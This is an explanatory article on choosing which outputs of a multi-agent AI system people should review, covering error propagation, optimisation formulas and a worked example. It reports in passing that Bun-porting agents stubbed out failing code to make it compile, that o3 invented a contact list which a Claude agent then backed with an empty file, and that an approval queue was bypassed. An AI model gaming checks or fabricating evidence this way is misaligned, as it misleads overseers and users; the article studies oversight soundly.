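# Placing Scarce Human Review in a Dependency Graph of Agent Outputs

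## What is the problem of placing human review in a task graph?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, usually language models that run in a loop with tools, which divide up a job and build on one another's results. For example, one agent writes a plan, another gathers the data the plan calls for, and several more analyse the data. The people responsible for the outcome want to check this work, but agents produce it faster than anyone can read it, and an undetected error in the plan can spoil the data and every analysis after it. The problem of placing human review is to decide which outputs a person should check, given the reviewer's limited time and how the outputs depend on one another. Similar problems arise in older fields, such as deciding where to inspect goods on a factory line.

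In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. One engineer supervised, and at the peak about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once. To keep up with the roughly 49,000 lines of Zig translated each day, someone reading for eight hours a day would have to read about 100 lines a minute, and the translation added more than a million lines.

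Sumner read Claude's work selectively. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. A second file set out how long each piece of memory should stay in use. All 1,448 translated files had to follow these two documents, and Sumner read both himself. He then tried the procedure on three files before starting it on the rest. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each change, and Bun's test suite, with over a million assertions, ran on the result. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading much of the code, though nowhere near all of it.

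Sumner merged the port on 14 May after the whole test suite passed, and Sumner and colleagues (2026) announced the Rust version in August in *Bun 1.4*. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of them fixed by then, but there may have been many more that no one had found. Kelley (2026) objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the same test suite had let plenty of bugs through in the Zig code, so there is little reason to trust it to catch everything in a million new lines that no person had reviewed. Kelley created Zig and has a long quarrel with the Bun project, but the objection does not depend on either fact.

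Even so, Bun was a favourable case. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz names two conditions for repeating the rewrite: an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well. Most work that people hand to agents has no such test suite. Jarmak (2026) remarks in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large codebases was scarce before agents wrote any of the code. Agents make the shortage worse because they reduce the effort needed for everything except judgment, which is roughly the argument of *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026).

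### Outputs, edges and errors

A *task graph* is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are agent outputs (a plan, a table, a file of code), and an edge runs from one output to another if an agent used the first to make the second. When an agent revises a draft after criticism, the new version counts as a separate node, so the revision doesn't create a cycle. Some software already runs agents in this form. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, represents an agent as a graph of steps, orders them so that each step comes after the ones it needs, and lets a human replace any model in the graph.

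The *fan-out* of an output is the number of outputs that directly use it, and its *fan-in* is the number that it directly uses. In the Bun port, the translation guide had a fan-out of 1,448, and each translated file had a fan-in of at least two because it used the guide and the memory file. The *dependents* of an output are all the outputs that use it, directly or through others. A *deliverable* is an output that leaves the system and whose correctness has value of its own. Users of Bun run the program and never open the guide, so an error in the guide harms them only if it gets into the program.

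A *review* is a person's check of one output, which may lead to its correction or rejection. A *verifier* is an automated check by another model or a test program. Reviews can miss errors, so each has a *catch rate*, the probability that it finds an error if there is one. Errors do not always spread. For example, an analyst may never use the one bad column in a dataset. The *transmission probability* of an edge is the probability that an error in one output makes the output that uses it wrong.

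An output can therefore be wrong in two ways. *Meta-Agent* (2026), a system that builds and repairs groups of agents, distinguishes local errors, which an agent makes despite correct inputs, from upstream errors, which come from something the agent relied on. Measuring only how often the final analyses are wrong combines the rates of both kinds of error, so reviewing the analyses may seem urgent when the problem is in the plan.

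### The choice as an optimisation problem

The task is to choose which outputs to review, within the *review budget* (the number of reviews or hours available), to minimize the expected loss from errors plus the cost of the reviews.

In symbols, let V be the set of all outputs and S the set that people review. Reviewing output v costs c(v) and takes b(v) hours out of a budget of B. For each deliverable d, let h(d) be the loss if d leaves the system wrong, and q(d, S) the probability that it does so when people review exactly the outputs in S. The expected loss is then

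L(S) = Σ h(d) · q(d, S), summed over all deliverables d,

and the problem is to

choose S ⊆ V to minimise L(S) + Σ c(v), subject to Σ b(v) ≤ B, with both sums over v in S.

The problem includes both a review cost, c(v), and a budget because most organisations fall between two extremes. If an organisation has already paid its reviewers and has nothing else for them to do, c(v) is zero and only the budget limits what it can review. If it can hire as many reviewers as it likes, there is no budget limit, and c(v) determines what is worth reviewing.

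The *value of a review* of v is the expected loss that it averts, L(S) − L(S ∪ {v}), before subtracting the cost of the review. Most of the difficulty arises because this value depends on S. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the easier case of a queue of separate answers, none of which feeds another. It scores each answer by multiplying its probability of being wrong, how easily a reviewer could repair it, and its impact, then dividing by the cost of reviewing it. Finding the best set is then a knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. In a task graph the items have no fixed value. For example, the value of checking a dataset depends on whether anyone has checked the plan behind it. Trying every set is impractical for any large job. Bun's translated files and the two documents that governed them make up 1,450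 outputs, and there are about 10²⁵ ways to pick ten of them.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published statement of the graph problem. Its nodes are the messages and results that agents produce at run time, and the task is to choose at most B of them as audit points so as to minimise "cumulative unchecked exposure". Each node's weight is the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last audited, multiplied by one plus the node's number of dependents. A node's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all the nodes that feed into it along at least one path with no audit point, and the total exposure is the sum over all nodes. Language models do the auditing, so the budget limits model calls rather than human time. The weights also contain no estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong or how much harm its failure would do. Exposure is a good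 proxy for L(S) only where the outputs that do the damage are those that have many dependents and come from agents that haven't been audited recently.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, do write the cost as the price of a check plus a penalty for the errors that remain. For a single step it is

κ + λ · (g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)μ),

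where κ is the price of the check, λ the penalty for a wrong output, g the probability that the step goes wrong by itself, μ the probability that its input was already wrong and ρ the catch rate. In this model a check intercepts only inherited errors, so even a perfect one leaves the step wrong with probability g. One could equally assume that a reviewer finds the fresh mistake and overlooks what came in from upstream. A formula for L(S) has to settle which errors a review can remove before it can rank anything.

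### Correcting, stopping and teaching

The simplest use of a review is to correct the output. The correction must also reach the outputs that depend on it, and if agents have already built on the faulty version, someone must rerun that work. Some errors also can't be fixed with the available evidence. Park and colleagues ranked 720 test answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and selected 144 for review. Ranking by risk of error alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by their fuller score selected 144. But the available evidence was enough to fix only about 43 of the errors in the first group, compared with about 102 in the second.

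That advantage exists only for a reviewer who corrects wrong answers. A reviewer who can only withhold them would have done almost equally well with either ranking, at least if all wrong answers matter equally. Suppose a deliverable is worth w if it is right and does further harm k if it is released wrong. Correcting a wrong deliverable saves w + k, while *stopping* its release saves only k, since the user still goes without. The harm k may be close to zero for a slide deck, but it makes up nearly all of w + k for a change to a hospital's drug-dosing software.

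Stopping requires a *checkpoint*, a point in the graph where work halts, or is marked provisional, until a person has reviewed it. Jarmak describes building a human approval queue for decisions an agent was not permitted to make. An audit later found ways around it. Some scripts continued when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. Jarmak concludes that a gate that cannot change what happens next "records assent and nothing more". In the formula, such a gate has a cost and no value, as does a checkpoint that comes after an irreversible step.

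A review can also help prevent later errors by showing where errors arise. When the agents translating Bun were told to get the code to compile, they took this as permission to stub out whatever failed. Sumner changed the reviewing agents' instructions rather than fixing the stubs, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Reading a few outputs had improved thousands that nobody read. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) describes a model by Lykouris and Weng in which human review both corrects errors and supplies feedback, but the feedback arrives late and only for reviewed cases. A team that reviews only what already looks risky therefore learns nothing about the rest. L(S) omits the benefit of learning from reviews because it falls mostly on later task graphs, so it can make sense to review an output even when doing so has little value for the current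 one.

### A five-output example

Even a small task graph shows most of the difficulties. An agent writes a plan P. Another agent uses P to build a dataset D, and three more use D to write the analyses A1, A2 and A3.

| Output | Uses | Probability of an error of its own | Fan-out | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (plan) | nothing | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |
| D (dataset) | P | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| A1, A2, A3 (analyses) | D | 0.20 each | 0 | 0 |

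The errors are independent. Any upstream error spoils all dependents, so every transmission probability is 1. A review always fixes the reviewed output's own error but not the errors it inherited, which is the reverse of what Anand and Singh assume. Corrections reach the dependents without extra work.

In version one, each analysis is a deliverable worth 10, so a client who receives two sound analyses and one bad one still gets work worth 20. In version two, the three analyses form a single report worth 30, and the report is right only if all three are. The edges, the error rates and the total at stake are the same in both versions.

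This example deliberately includes a trade-off. The plan has the most dependents but is the least likely to be wrong, while the analyses are the most likely to be wrong but their errors affect no other outputs. Five outputs give only 32 possible sets to review, few enough to check by hand, but the best choice is still not obvious from the table.

### Dependencies, error rates and harms in practice

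The example gives all the inputs, but in practice people have to find them, starting with the edges. An agent that draws up the task graph in advance can make mistakes in it. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) discusses plans with missing dependencies and with spurious ones. Simple checks on the graph can find a cycle or an unreachable node, but a missing edge shows up only at run time, when a later step fails its own checks. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark for such plans, found that machine-made graphs seldom left out a subtask and that their main weaknesses were redundant tasks and poor dependencies. Missing and spurious edges both matter for review because they make the graph show too few or too many tasks depending on an output.

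Records of what the agents did are better evidence than plans, but they also have gaps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked a Claude agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name on it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days looking for it. The false belief passed through the file system without any message, so a task graph drawn from the agents' messages would have lacked the edges along which it spread.

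Error rates are hard to estimate because errors in important outputs are often rare. Suppose a team reviews 20 plans, each wrong with probability 0.05 as in the example, and never misses an error. The team still has a 36 percent chance of finding none, and it could then easily conclude that plans need no review. The team also needs to measure its catch rate. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers find. They recommend doing this under a normal workload, because tired reviewers find fewer.

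Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that several agents may inherit the same source or premise and repeat the same error, so that a large majority vote reflects a single mistake. If the shared source is itself an output, adding it to the graph as a node lets a person review it. A weakness in the underlying model is harder to deal with because it isn't an output that a person can review. In the Bun port, for example, Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so such a weakness could affect both steps. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

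Harms may be the hardest input to supply, because they depend on what users do later. One fault in the Bun port printed a stray letter after package names. Another was a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects had more than that and crashed, though a reviewer would have seen only a single constant on a single line. Park and colleagues had to assign harms of 1, 2 or 3 according to the type of error, and they note that their score can be read as an expected benefit only if losses add up across answers. Losses add up in version one of the example but not in version two. Someone has to ask the client how they plan to use the three analyses, because that determines whether they count as three deliverables or one.

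## How does an error in one agent's output spread to others?

An agent that uses a faulty output may *pass the error on* by producing something wrong itself, or *repair* it by noticing the mistake or working around it. The five-output example left out repair by assuming that an upstream error always makes every dependent output wrong. The graph *amplifies* an error when one faulty output makes several dependent outputs wrong. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also considers the case where an agent receives a correct answer and wrongly overrides it. This is a new local error that upstream review would not have prevented.

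*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses "amplification" differently, to mean the error rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent doing the same task. A ratio below one means the group suppresses errors overall. The ratio helps in choosing between a group and a single agent, but it can't show whether any particular error spread.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in which no errors had been planted. A language model found 3,044 local errors and classified what became of each. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3 percent of cases and worked around it in 14.3 percent. A managing agent steered the work away from the problem in 9.8 percent. Some other agent fixed the error in only 1.4 percent, which is little reason to trust the next agent in line to catch a mistake. In 17.6 percent,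 the error went unrepaired and was accepted in later work. The remaining 36.6 percent were cases of little interest, such as duplicated work. The count leaves out errors that decided a failure on their own, so it probably understates how often serious errors spread.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its visible symptom in 95 failed runs. This gap makes it hard to trace a failure to its source. Commonly, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and someone then acted on it.

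### What lets an agent repair an inherited error

An error is less likely to spread when the agent that receives it can work out the right answer without the faulty output. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They had four small language models solve 120 arithmetic word problems in four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. They planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output. When each later stage received only the previous stage's output, three of the models kept between 23 and 37 percent of their fault-free accuracy. When the later stages also received the original problem, those models kept about 70 percent. The fourth model solved only 20 percent of the problems without the fault when each later stage received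 only the previous stage's output, and the fault made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the stage directly after the fault. Blanking out the problem's words removed the benefit, so the gain did not come from the longer prompt. Passing along the whole message history instead of the problem also passed along the fault. Bu and colleagues also tried adding an inspector agent. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no results on two of the models. Letting the inspector see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points across the four models.

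The probability that an error passes along an edge depends on what else the receiving agent can see. An analyst with only the dataset can't compare it with the raw survey responses, so it is less likely to notice a miscoded column. Giving later agents the original sources takes no human time, so it makes sense to do this before deciding where to assign reviews.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single handoffs between agents and found that a wrong message pulls the receiving agent towards that specific wrong answer, even when the agent has enough evidence to correct it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents that operate computers took over half-finished work from their own failed runs, without being warned that it contained an error. The best agent recognised the error 44 percent of the time. Agents often identified a problem but left it in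 place or fixed only some of its consequences. On average across the six, runs that recognised the error succeeded 15.6 percent of the time, and runs that didn't succeeded 12.2 percent of the time. These cases are harder than average because they all came from runs that had already failed.

### Spread among agents that talk in rounds

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of epidemics to agents that exchange messages in rounds. The nodes of their graph are agents rather than outputs, so the graph can contain loops: a supervisor reads a worker's message and the worker reads the supervisor's reply. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim in round t, meaning that it states the claim or relies on it. Then

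sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. Here β is the transmission probability of a link in one round, and δ is the recovery rate, the probability that an agent that holds the claim drops it during a round.

The first term covers an agent that holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet and adopts it from at least one message. Suppose β is 0.67 and the agent reads messages from two others, each of which holds the claim with probability 0.5. The probability that the agent doesn't adopt the claim from a given message is 1 − 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.665. The probability that it adopts the claim from neither message is 0.665², or about 0.44, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.56.

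While the claim is still rare, two messages seldom convince the same agent in the same round, and nearly every agent is still free to adopt it. The rule then simplifies to

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + β · Σ sⱼ(t).

In matrix form this is s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t), where I is the identity matrix and A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The claim grows at first if

β · ρ(A) > δ,

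where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. (Strictly, it is the largest in absolute value.)

The eigenvalue measures how strongly the graph feeds a claim back to the agents that spread it. Suppose each agent holds a number and, in every round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers held by the agents whose output it reads. For certain starting proportions, every agent's number grows by the same factor each round. The largest such factor is the eigenvalue.

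Suppose aidealized system has a supervisor and four workers, and each worker exchanges messages only with the supervisor. If the supervisor starts with 2 units and each worker with 1, then after one round the supervisor receives 4 units, 1 from each worker, and each worker receives 2 from the supervisor. Every amount has doubled, so the eigenvalue is 2 and the condition is 2β > δ. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the number of agents holding the claim shrinks by about 10 percent a round, because 1 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. With β = 0.2 and the same δ, it grows by about 10 percent a round.

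Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving a random codeword to one of five agents and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds and 20 trials. The eigenvalues in the table follow from the shape of each graph.

| Arrangement | Who reads whom | β | δ | Largest eigenvalue | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A supervisor and four workers read each other | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
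| Layered | Each agent reads the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Decentralised | Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.98 |

The codeword reached nearly everyone in both groups, so the decentralised group's lower transmission value (β) didn't make it safer. Each of its links passed the codeword on about half as often as a link in the centralised group, but it had 20 links instead of 8. Multiplying β by the eigenvalue gives 1.48 for the decentralised group and 1.34 for the centralised one.

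These estimates also measure how readily agents repeat a meaningless string. An agent might examine a factual claim more critically, or it might repeat the claim more readily if it seems plausible. Xie and colleagues call the growth condition a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

Another of their tests supports that caution. They added an automated layer that checks the claims in each message against those it has already confirmed and blocks any that conflict. In a LangGraph team with a supervisor, even the lightest version cut the fitted transmission probability from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of agents holding the planted claim from 80 to 18 percent. The growth condition still held because the fitted recovery rate was zero, but the claim spread too slowly to reach most agents before the job ended. For a short job, the speed of growth matters more than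 whether the condition holds.

### Errors that start with a supervisor or a worker

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work and tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89.2 percent did in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams included a reviewing agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread. This is a severe test because language models are trained to follow their standing instructions. Other agents might be less likely to adopt a mistake that one agent makes in passing.

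In the two frameworks with a supervisor, the infection rate depended heavily on where the error started. In CrewAI, the rate was 100 percent when the error started with the supervisor and 15.9 percent when it started with a worker. In LangGraph, the rates were 100 and 9.7 percent. A worker's error can reach the other workers only through the supervisor, which may ignore it.

The simple model doesn't fully explain this gap. These teams had four agents, and for a supervisor with three workers, the linear approximation gives an error at the supervisor an initial advantage of only about 1.7 to 1 over an error at a worker, while the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. This is likely because the model uses the same transmission probability for every link, while workers probably take a supervisor's instructions more seriously than a supervisor takes a worker's report. If so, counting links understates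 the danger of errors in plans and instructions and overstates the danger of errors in workers' reports.

### Counting paths in a task graph

The codeword reached 92 percent of the agents in the layered graph, even though the table gives that graph an eigenvalue of zero, which means the growth condition can never hold. Every graph without cycles has an eigenvalue of zero, because nothing returns to an agent that has already passed it on, and so spreading stops at the end of the longest path. The growth condition describes claims that circulate and reinforce themselves, so it fits a group discussion but doesn't predict how far an error spreads through a task graph.

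In a task graph one adds up paths instead. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, treat each call to an agent as a separate node, so that even a debate over several rounds unrolls into a graph without cycles. If the matrix W holds the strength of transmission along each edge, the total effect of an error is

I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where L is the length of the longest path. W covers the direct effects, W² the effects along paths of two edges, and so on. The sum always ends, so there is no threshold that separates growth from decline.

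In the five-output example, suppose that every edge has a transmission probability p instead of 1. An error in the plan spoils the dataset with probability p and each of the three analyses with probability p², so it spoils p + 3p² other outputs on average. An error in the dataset spoils 3p. With p = 1 these come to 4 and 3, the numbers of dependents. With p = 0.5 they come to 1.25 and 1.5, so an error in the dataset now does more damage than one in the plan. The order switches at p = 2/3. Dependents that are several steps away count for much less once agents repair some of what they inherit. (Where separate paths from the same error rejoin, adding them up overstates the probability of failure, because it counts twice the cases in which both paths carry the error.)

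Yu and colleagues tested whether measurements of single agents can predict the behaviour of a whole system. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, measured how much each agent's output changed in response to its input, and multiplied these responses along the graph. They used the results to rank conditions by how strongly the final output would react. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for the best method that skipped the intermediate agents. The estimates stabilised after about 100 measurements per agent. The predicted sizes were much less accurate than the ranking, and they describe how much the text changes, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

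In the same experiments, a planted error did more damage when all the agents shared it. Accuracy on questions that require several documents fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error reached a single agent, averaged over six ways of organising the agents, and by 16 to 27 points when the same error was in the agents' shared input. The other agents could outvote or correct a single misled agent, but when the error was in the shared input, no agent had a clean version to compare it with.

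### Repairing one error and running the rest again

Besides planting an error to see what it can cause, one can repair an error in a real failed run and see whether the later ones disappear. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) did this in *EDGE* with TRAIL and MAST, two public collections of agent runs with several labelled errors each. They first looked for pairs of error types in which one usually comes before the other and makes it more likely, then narrowed these down to 13 suspected links in TRAIL and 23 in MAST.

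To test a link from error A to error B, GPT-4o rewrote the step containing A, and a separate call to the same model judged whether A was gone. The run then continued from the repaired step with all tool results unchanged, and a judge checked whether B still appeared. In TRAIL, B disappeared in 57.5 percent of trials. In MAST, where a language model had to simulate the rest of the conversation, the judge couldn't observe the effect in about 70 percent of trials. Hou and colleagues confirmed 12 of the 13 links in TRAIL and 11 of the 23 links in MAST.

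Some of these confirmations are weak. A link counted as confirmed if repairing A reduced B by more than 15 percentage points, and a single successful repair could be enough. The repaired run was also compared with the original run. Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so B might have disappeared in a second run without any repair. The method can also miss effects, because freezing the tool results hides errors that spread through a changed search or file.

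To account for chance, Huang and colleagues also re-ran each case without a repair. On one set of mathematics problems, 49.4 percent of failed runs succeeded after an error was repaired, but 42.1 percent succeeded when re-run without any repair. On a general knowledge test with a different system, the figures were 47.2 percent and 1 percent. Repair clearly helped in four of the seven combinations of system and test, by 23 to 46 percentage points over a plain re-run. In the other three, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the repairs, so some of the gain may have come from a stronger model doing part of the work.

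Hou and colleagues conclude from their confirmed links that fixing an upstream error type with many effects prevents more later errors than fixing the symptoms. In TRAIL, for example, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context. But their conclusion is an inference, since they did not test a repair strategy as a whole.

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly. They damaged the instructions of selected agents, then compared methods for repairing the system by restoring the instructions of at most one agent. Their own method chose the agent whose work had declined by more than the decline in its inputs could explain. Restoring that one agent's instructions raised accuracy from 0.17 to about 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32. This was better than repairing a random agent, the last agent, or the agent whose output had changed most. A run with several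 unrelated faults would be harder to fix.

### Connections that help accuracy and spread errors

Links between agents can spread errors, but they also improve accuracy by letting an agent compare several independent answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove that it can be impossible to both limit the spread of errors and improve accuracy.

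In this model, each agent adopts the majority answer among its own and its neighbours', which are all independent and equally likely to be right. Let k be the smallest number of neighbours that gives the desired accuracy. An error multiplies if each agent that holds it passes it to more than one other on average. If every agent has k neighbours, this average is q · τ · k, where q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the error and τ is the exposure each link carries before the sender drops the error. In an uneven network, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix replaces k, and it is at least k if every agent has at least k neighbours. So if q · τ · k is 1 or more, no network is both accurate enough and safe from multiplying errors.

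Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. If τ is 0.12 and exposed agents adopt an error one time in three, the error spreads to an average of 0.64 of those 16 neighbours, and an agent can safely have up to 24. If exposed agents adopt it two times in three, the average rises to 1.28, and no network is both safe and accurate enough. If they adopt it one time in six, it is safe to link every agent to every other. Agents can therefore safely have more neighbours when they are less likely to adopt errors.

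The conflict depends on whether each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers. If it does, every new reader weakens the other links, and Niu and colleagues prove that the number of links then has no effect on whether a new error starts to multiply. But an error in a file misleads the tenth reader as easily as the first, so task graphs resemble the case in which each new link adds to the spread.

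The model overstates how much extra neighbours improve accuracy, because agents built on the same underlying model or using the same source make some of the same mistakes. Extra neighbours still give an error more ways to spread.

In an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3, errors spread as the theory predicts. An agent with a planted error misled an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five, which is always a third. But the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms the calculated effect of adding links but doesn't measure how readily agents accept errors in ordinary work.

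### Natural errors and stronger models

Most of these results come from planted errors, which researchers can place where they want and recognise later. Natural errors are more likely to arise where a task is hard for the model, and other agents built on the same model may find them equally hard to notice, which would make natural errors spread more than planted ones. But Huang and colleagues found that many natural errors are trivial, while researchers plant errors that matter. It isn't clear which difference has the larger effect.

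The spread of errors is also hard to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study in which three agents planned a trip with planted errors. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge model counted the report as another mistake. This method makes a team that catches errors look like one that spreads them. The codeword experiment has a similar weakness, because it counts any output that contains the codeword, whatever the agent says about it.

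The models in most of these experiments are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Bu and colleagues used small open models, and Hou and colleagues re-ran the failures with OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o. Stronger models seem to recover better from their own mistakes. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50 percent of the financial modelling tasks where it had made any, and finished 45 percent correctly. The weaker MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47 percent but finished only 9 percent correctly.

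A model's general ability poorly predicts how well it recovers from errors already in its input. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the shared input was wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 percent of tasks within three attempts when it started from scratch, but it recognised fewer than one in five inherited errors when it took over its own failed work.

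## Does an output with many dependents deserve review first?

Having many dependents is a reason to review an output, but not enough reason to review it first. The value of a review also depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how likely the reviewer is to notice the error, and whether the work built on the output would otherwise have been right. In both versions of the five-output example, the plan has the most dependents but is the least valuable output to review.

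### The value of one review

Take a single output v and suppose that nobody reviews anything else. Let e be the probability that v contains an error of its own, and r the catch rate. Let L₁ be the expected loss from all deliverables if v contains such an error, and L₀ the expected loss if it doesn't. Both average over everything else that could go wrong. Without a review, the expected loss is

e · L₁ + (1 − e) · L₀.

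A review removes the error with probability r, so it lowers the probability of an error from e to e(1 − r). Subtracting the new expected loss from the old one gives

value of a review = e · r · (L₁ − L₀).

The last factor is the loss that this error alone would cause. It is usually smaller than the total worth of the deliverables that depend on v, because later agents may repair the error and some of the deliverables would be wrong even if v were correct.

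Correcting one error is often not enough, because another can still make the run fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 34 of 95 failed runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting only the first would probably not have saved those runs. For 88 runs, the study also compared the step where it judged the failure began with the step that human annotators blamed. When the annotators blamed an earlier step, that step usually contained a real error, but the agents later repaired it and a different error caused the failure. An early error can therefore look like the cause of a failure even when correcting it would have averted almost no loss.

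A count of dependents is only a stand-in for L₁ − L₀, and it leaves out e and r. Using it to estimate even the loss means assuming that all dependents are equally valuable, that errors always spread, and that the dependents were otherwise right. A final deliverable also scores zero because it has no dependents, though it may be the only output the client sees.

### Solving the five-output example

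In version one, the client receives three separate analyses worth 10 each. An analysis is right only if the plan, the dataset and the analysis itself are all free of errors, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. Reviewing the dataset D removes the factor 0.90 and raises the probability to 0.76 for all three analyses, a gain of 30 × (0.76 − 0.684) = 2.28. Reviewing A1 raises it to 0.855, but only for A1, a gain of 10 × (0.855 − 0.684) = 1.71. Reviewing the plan P raises it to 0.72 for all three, a gain of 1.08.

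In version two, the analyses form one report worth 30, which is right only if all five outputs are free of errors. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80³, or about 0.438. The table gives the results for both versions. The catch rate is 1, so each value is the error probability times the loss. A2 and A3 have the same values as A1.

| Output | Dependents | Probability of an error of its own | Loss from this error alone, separate analyses | Value of review, separate analyses | Loss from this error alone, combined report | Value of review, combined report |
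|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0.05 | 21.60 | 1.08 | 13.82 | 0.69 |
| D | 3 | 0.10 | 22.80 | 2.28 | 14.59 | 1.46 |
| A1 | 0 | 0.20 | 8.55 | 1.71 | 16.42 | 3.28 |

With separate analyses, D ranks first for review although it is wrong only half as often as A1, because an error in D causes 2.7 times as much loss. The plan's extra dependent is the dataset, which has no value to the client by itself, so an error in either P or D threatens the same three analyses. An error in P causes slightly less additional loss than one in D. This is because D is more likely to be wrong than P, so the analyses that an error in P would spoil are more likely to be lost already.

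D's lead over A1 is fragile. If D's own error rate is below 1/13, or about 7.7 percent, reviewing A1 is more valuable. A team would struggle to distinguish that rate from 10 percent, because even after checking 100 similar datasets, its estimate would have a standard error of about three percentage points. D also loses its lead if a reviewer is less than three-quarters as likely to catch an error in a dataset as in an analysis, which is plausible if the dataset has 50,000 rows and the analysis has four pages.

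D's lead also depends on errors spreading reliably. If an error passes along each edge with probability p, D stays ahead only while p is above about 0.78. At p = 0.5, a review of A1 is worth 1.88 and a review of D only 1.17. Giving the analysts the raw survey responses would help them notice a faulty dataset, which would lower p and could make an analysis a better place for human review than the dataset.

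With a combined report, A1 comes first by a wide margin, and the number of dependents stops mattering altogether. Any error in any output ruins the whole report. The value of reviewing an output is then

30 · R · e / (1 − e),

where R is the current probability that the report is right. R is the same for all five outputs, so the ranking depends only on e. Engineers call this a series system, after a string of lamps that goes dark if any one of them fails. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures*, a 2016 paper on reliability, shows that both a standard measure of importance and a new one that the paper proposes favour the less reliable components in a series.

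One of the example's more debatable assumptions is that a reviewer finds only fresh errors. The rankings stay the same if a reviewer also repairs whatever errors the reviewed output has inherited. With separate analyses, reviewing D is then worth 3.48, A1 3.16 and P 1.08, so D's lead over A1 is smaller than before. With a combined report, reviewing A1 is worth 3.28, D 2.23 and P 0.69.

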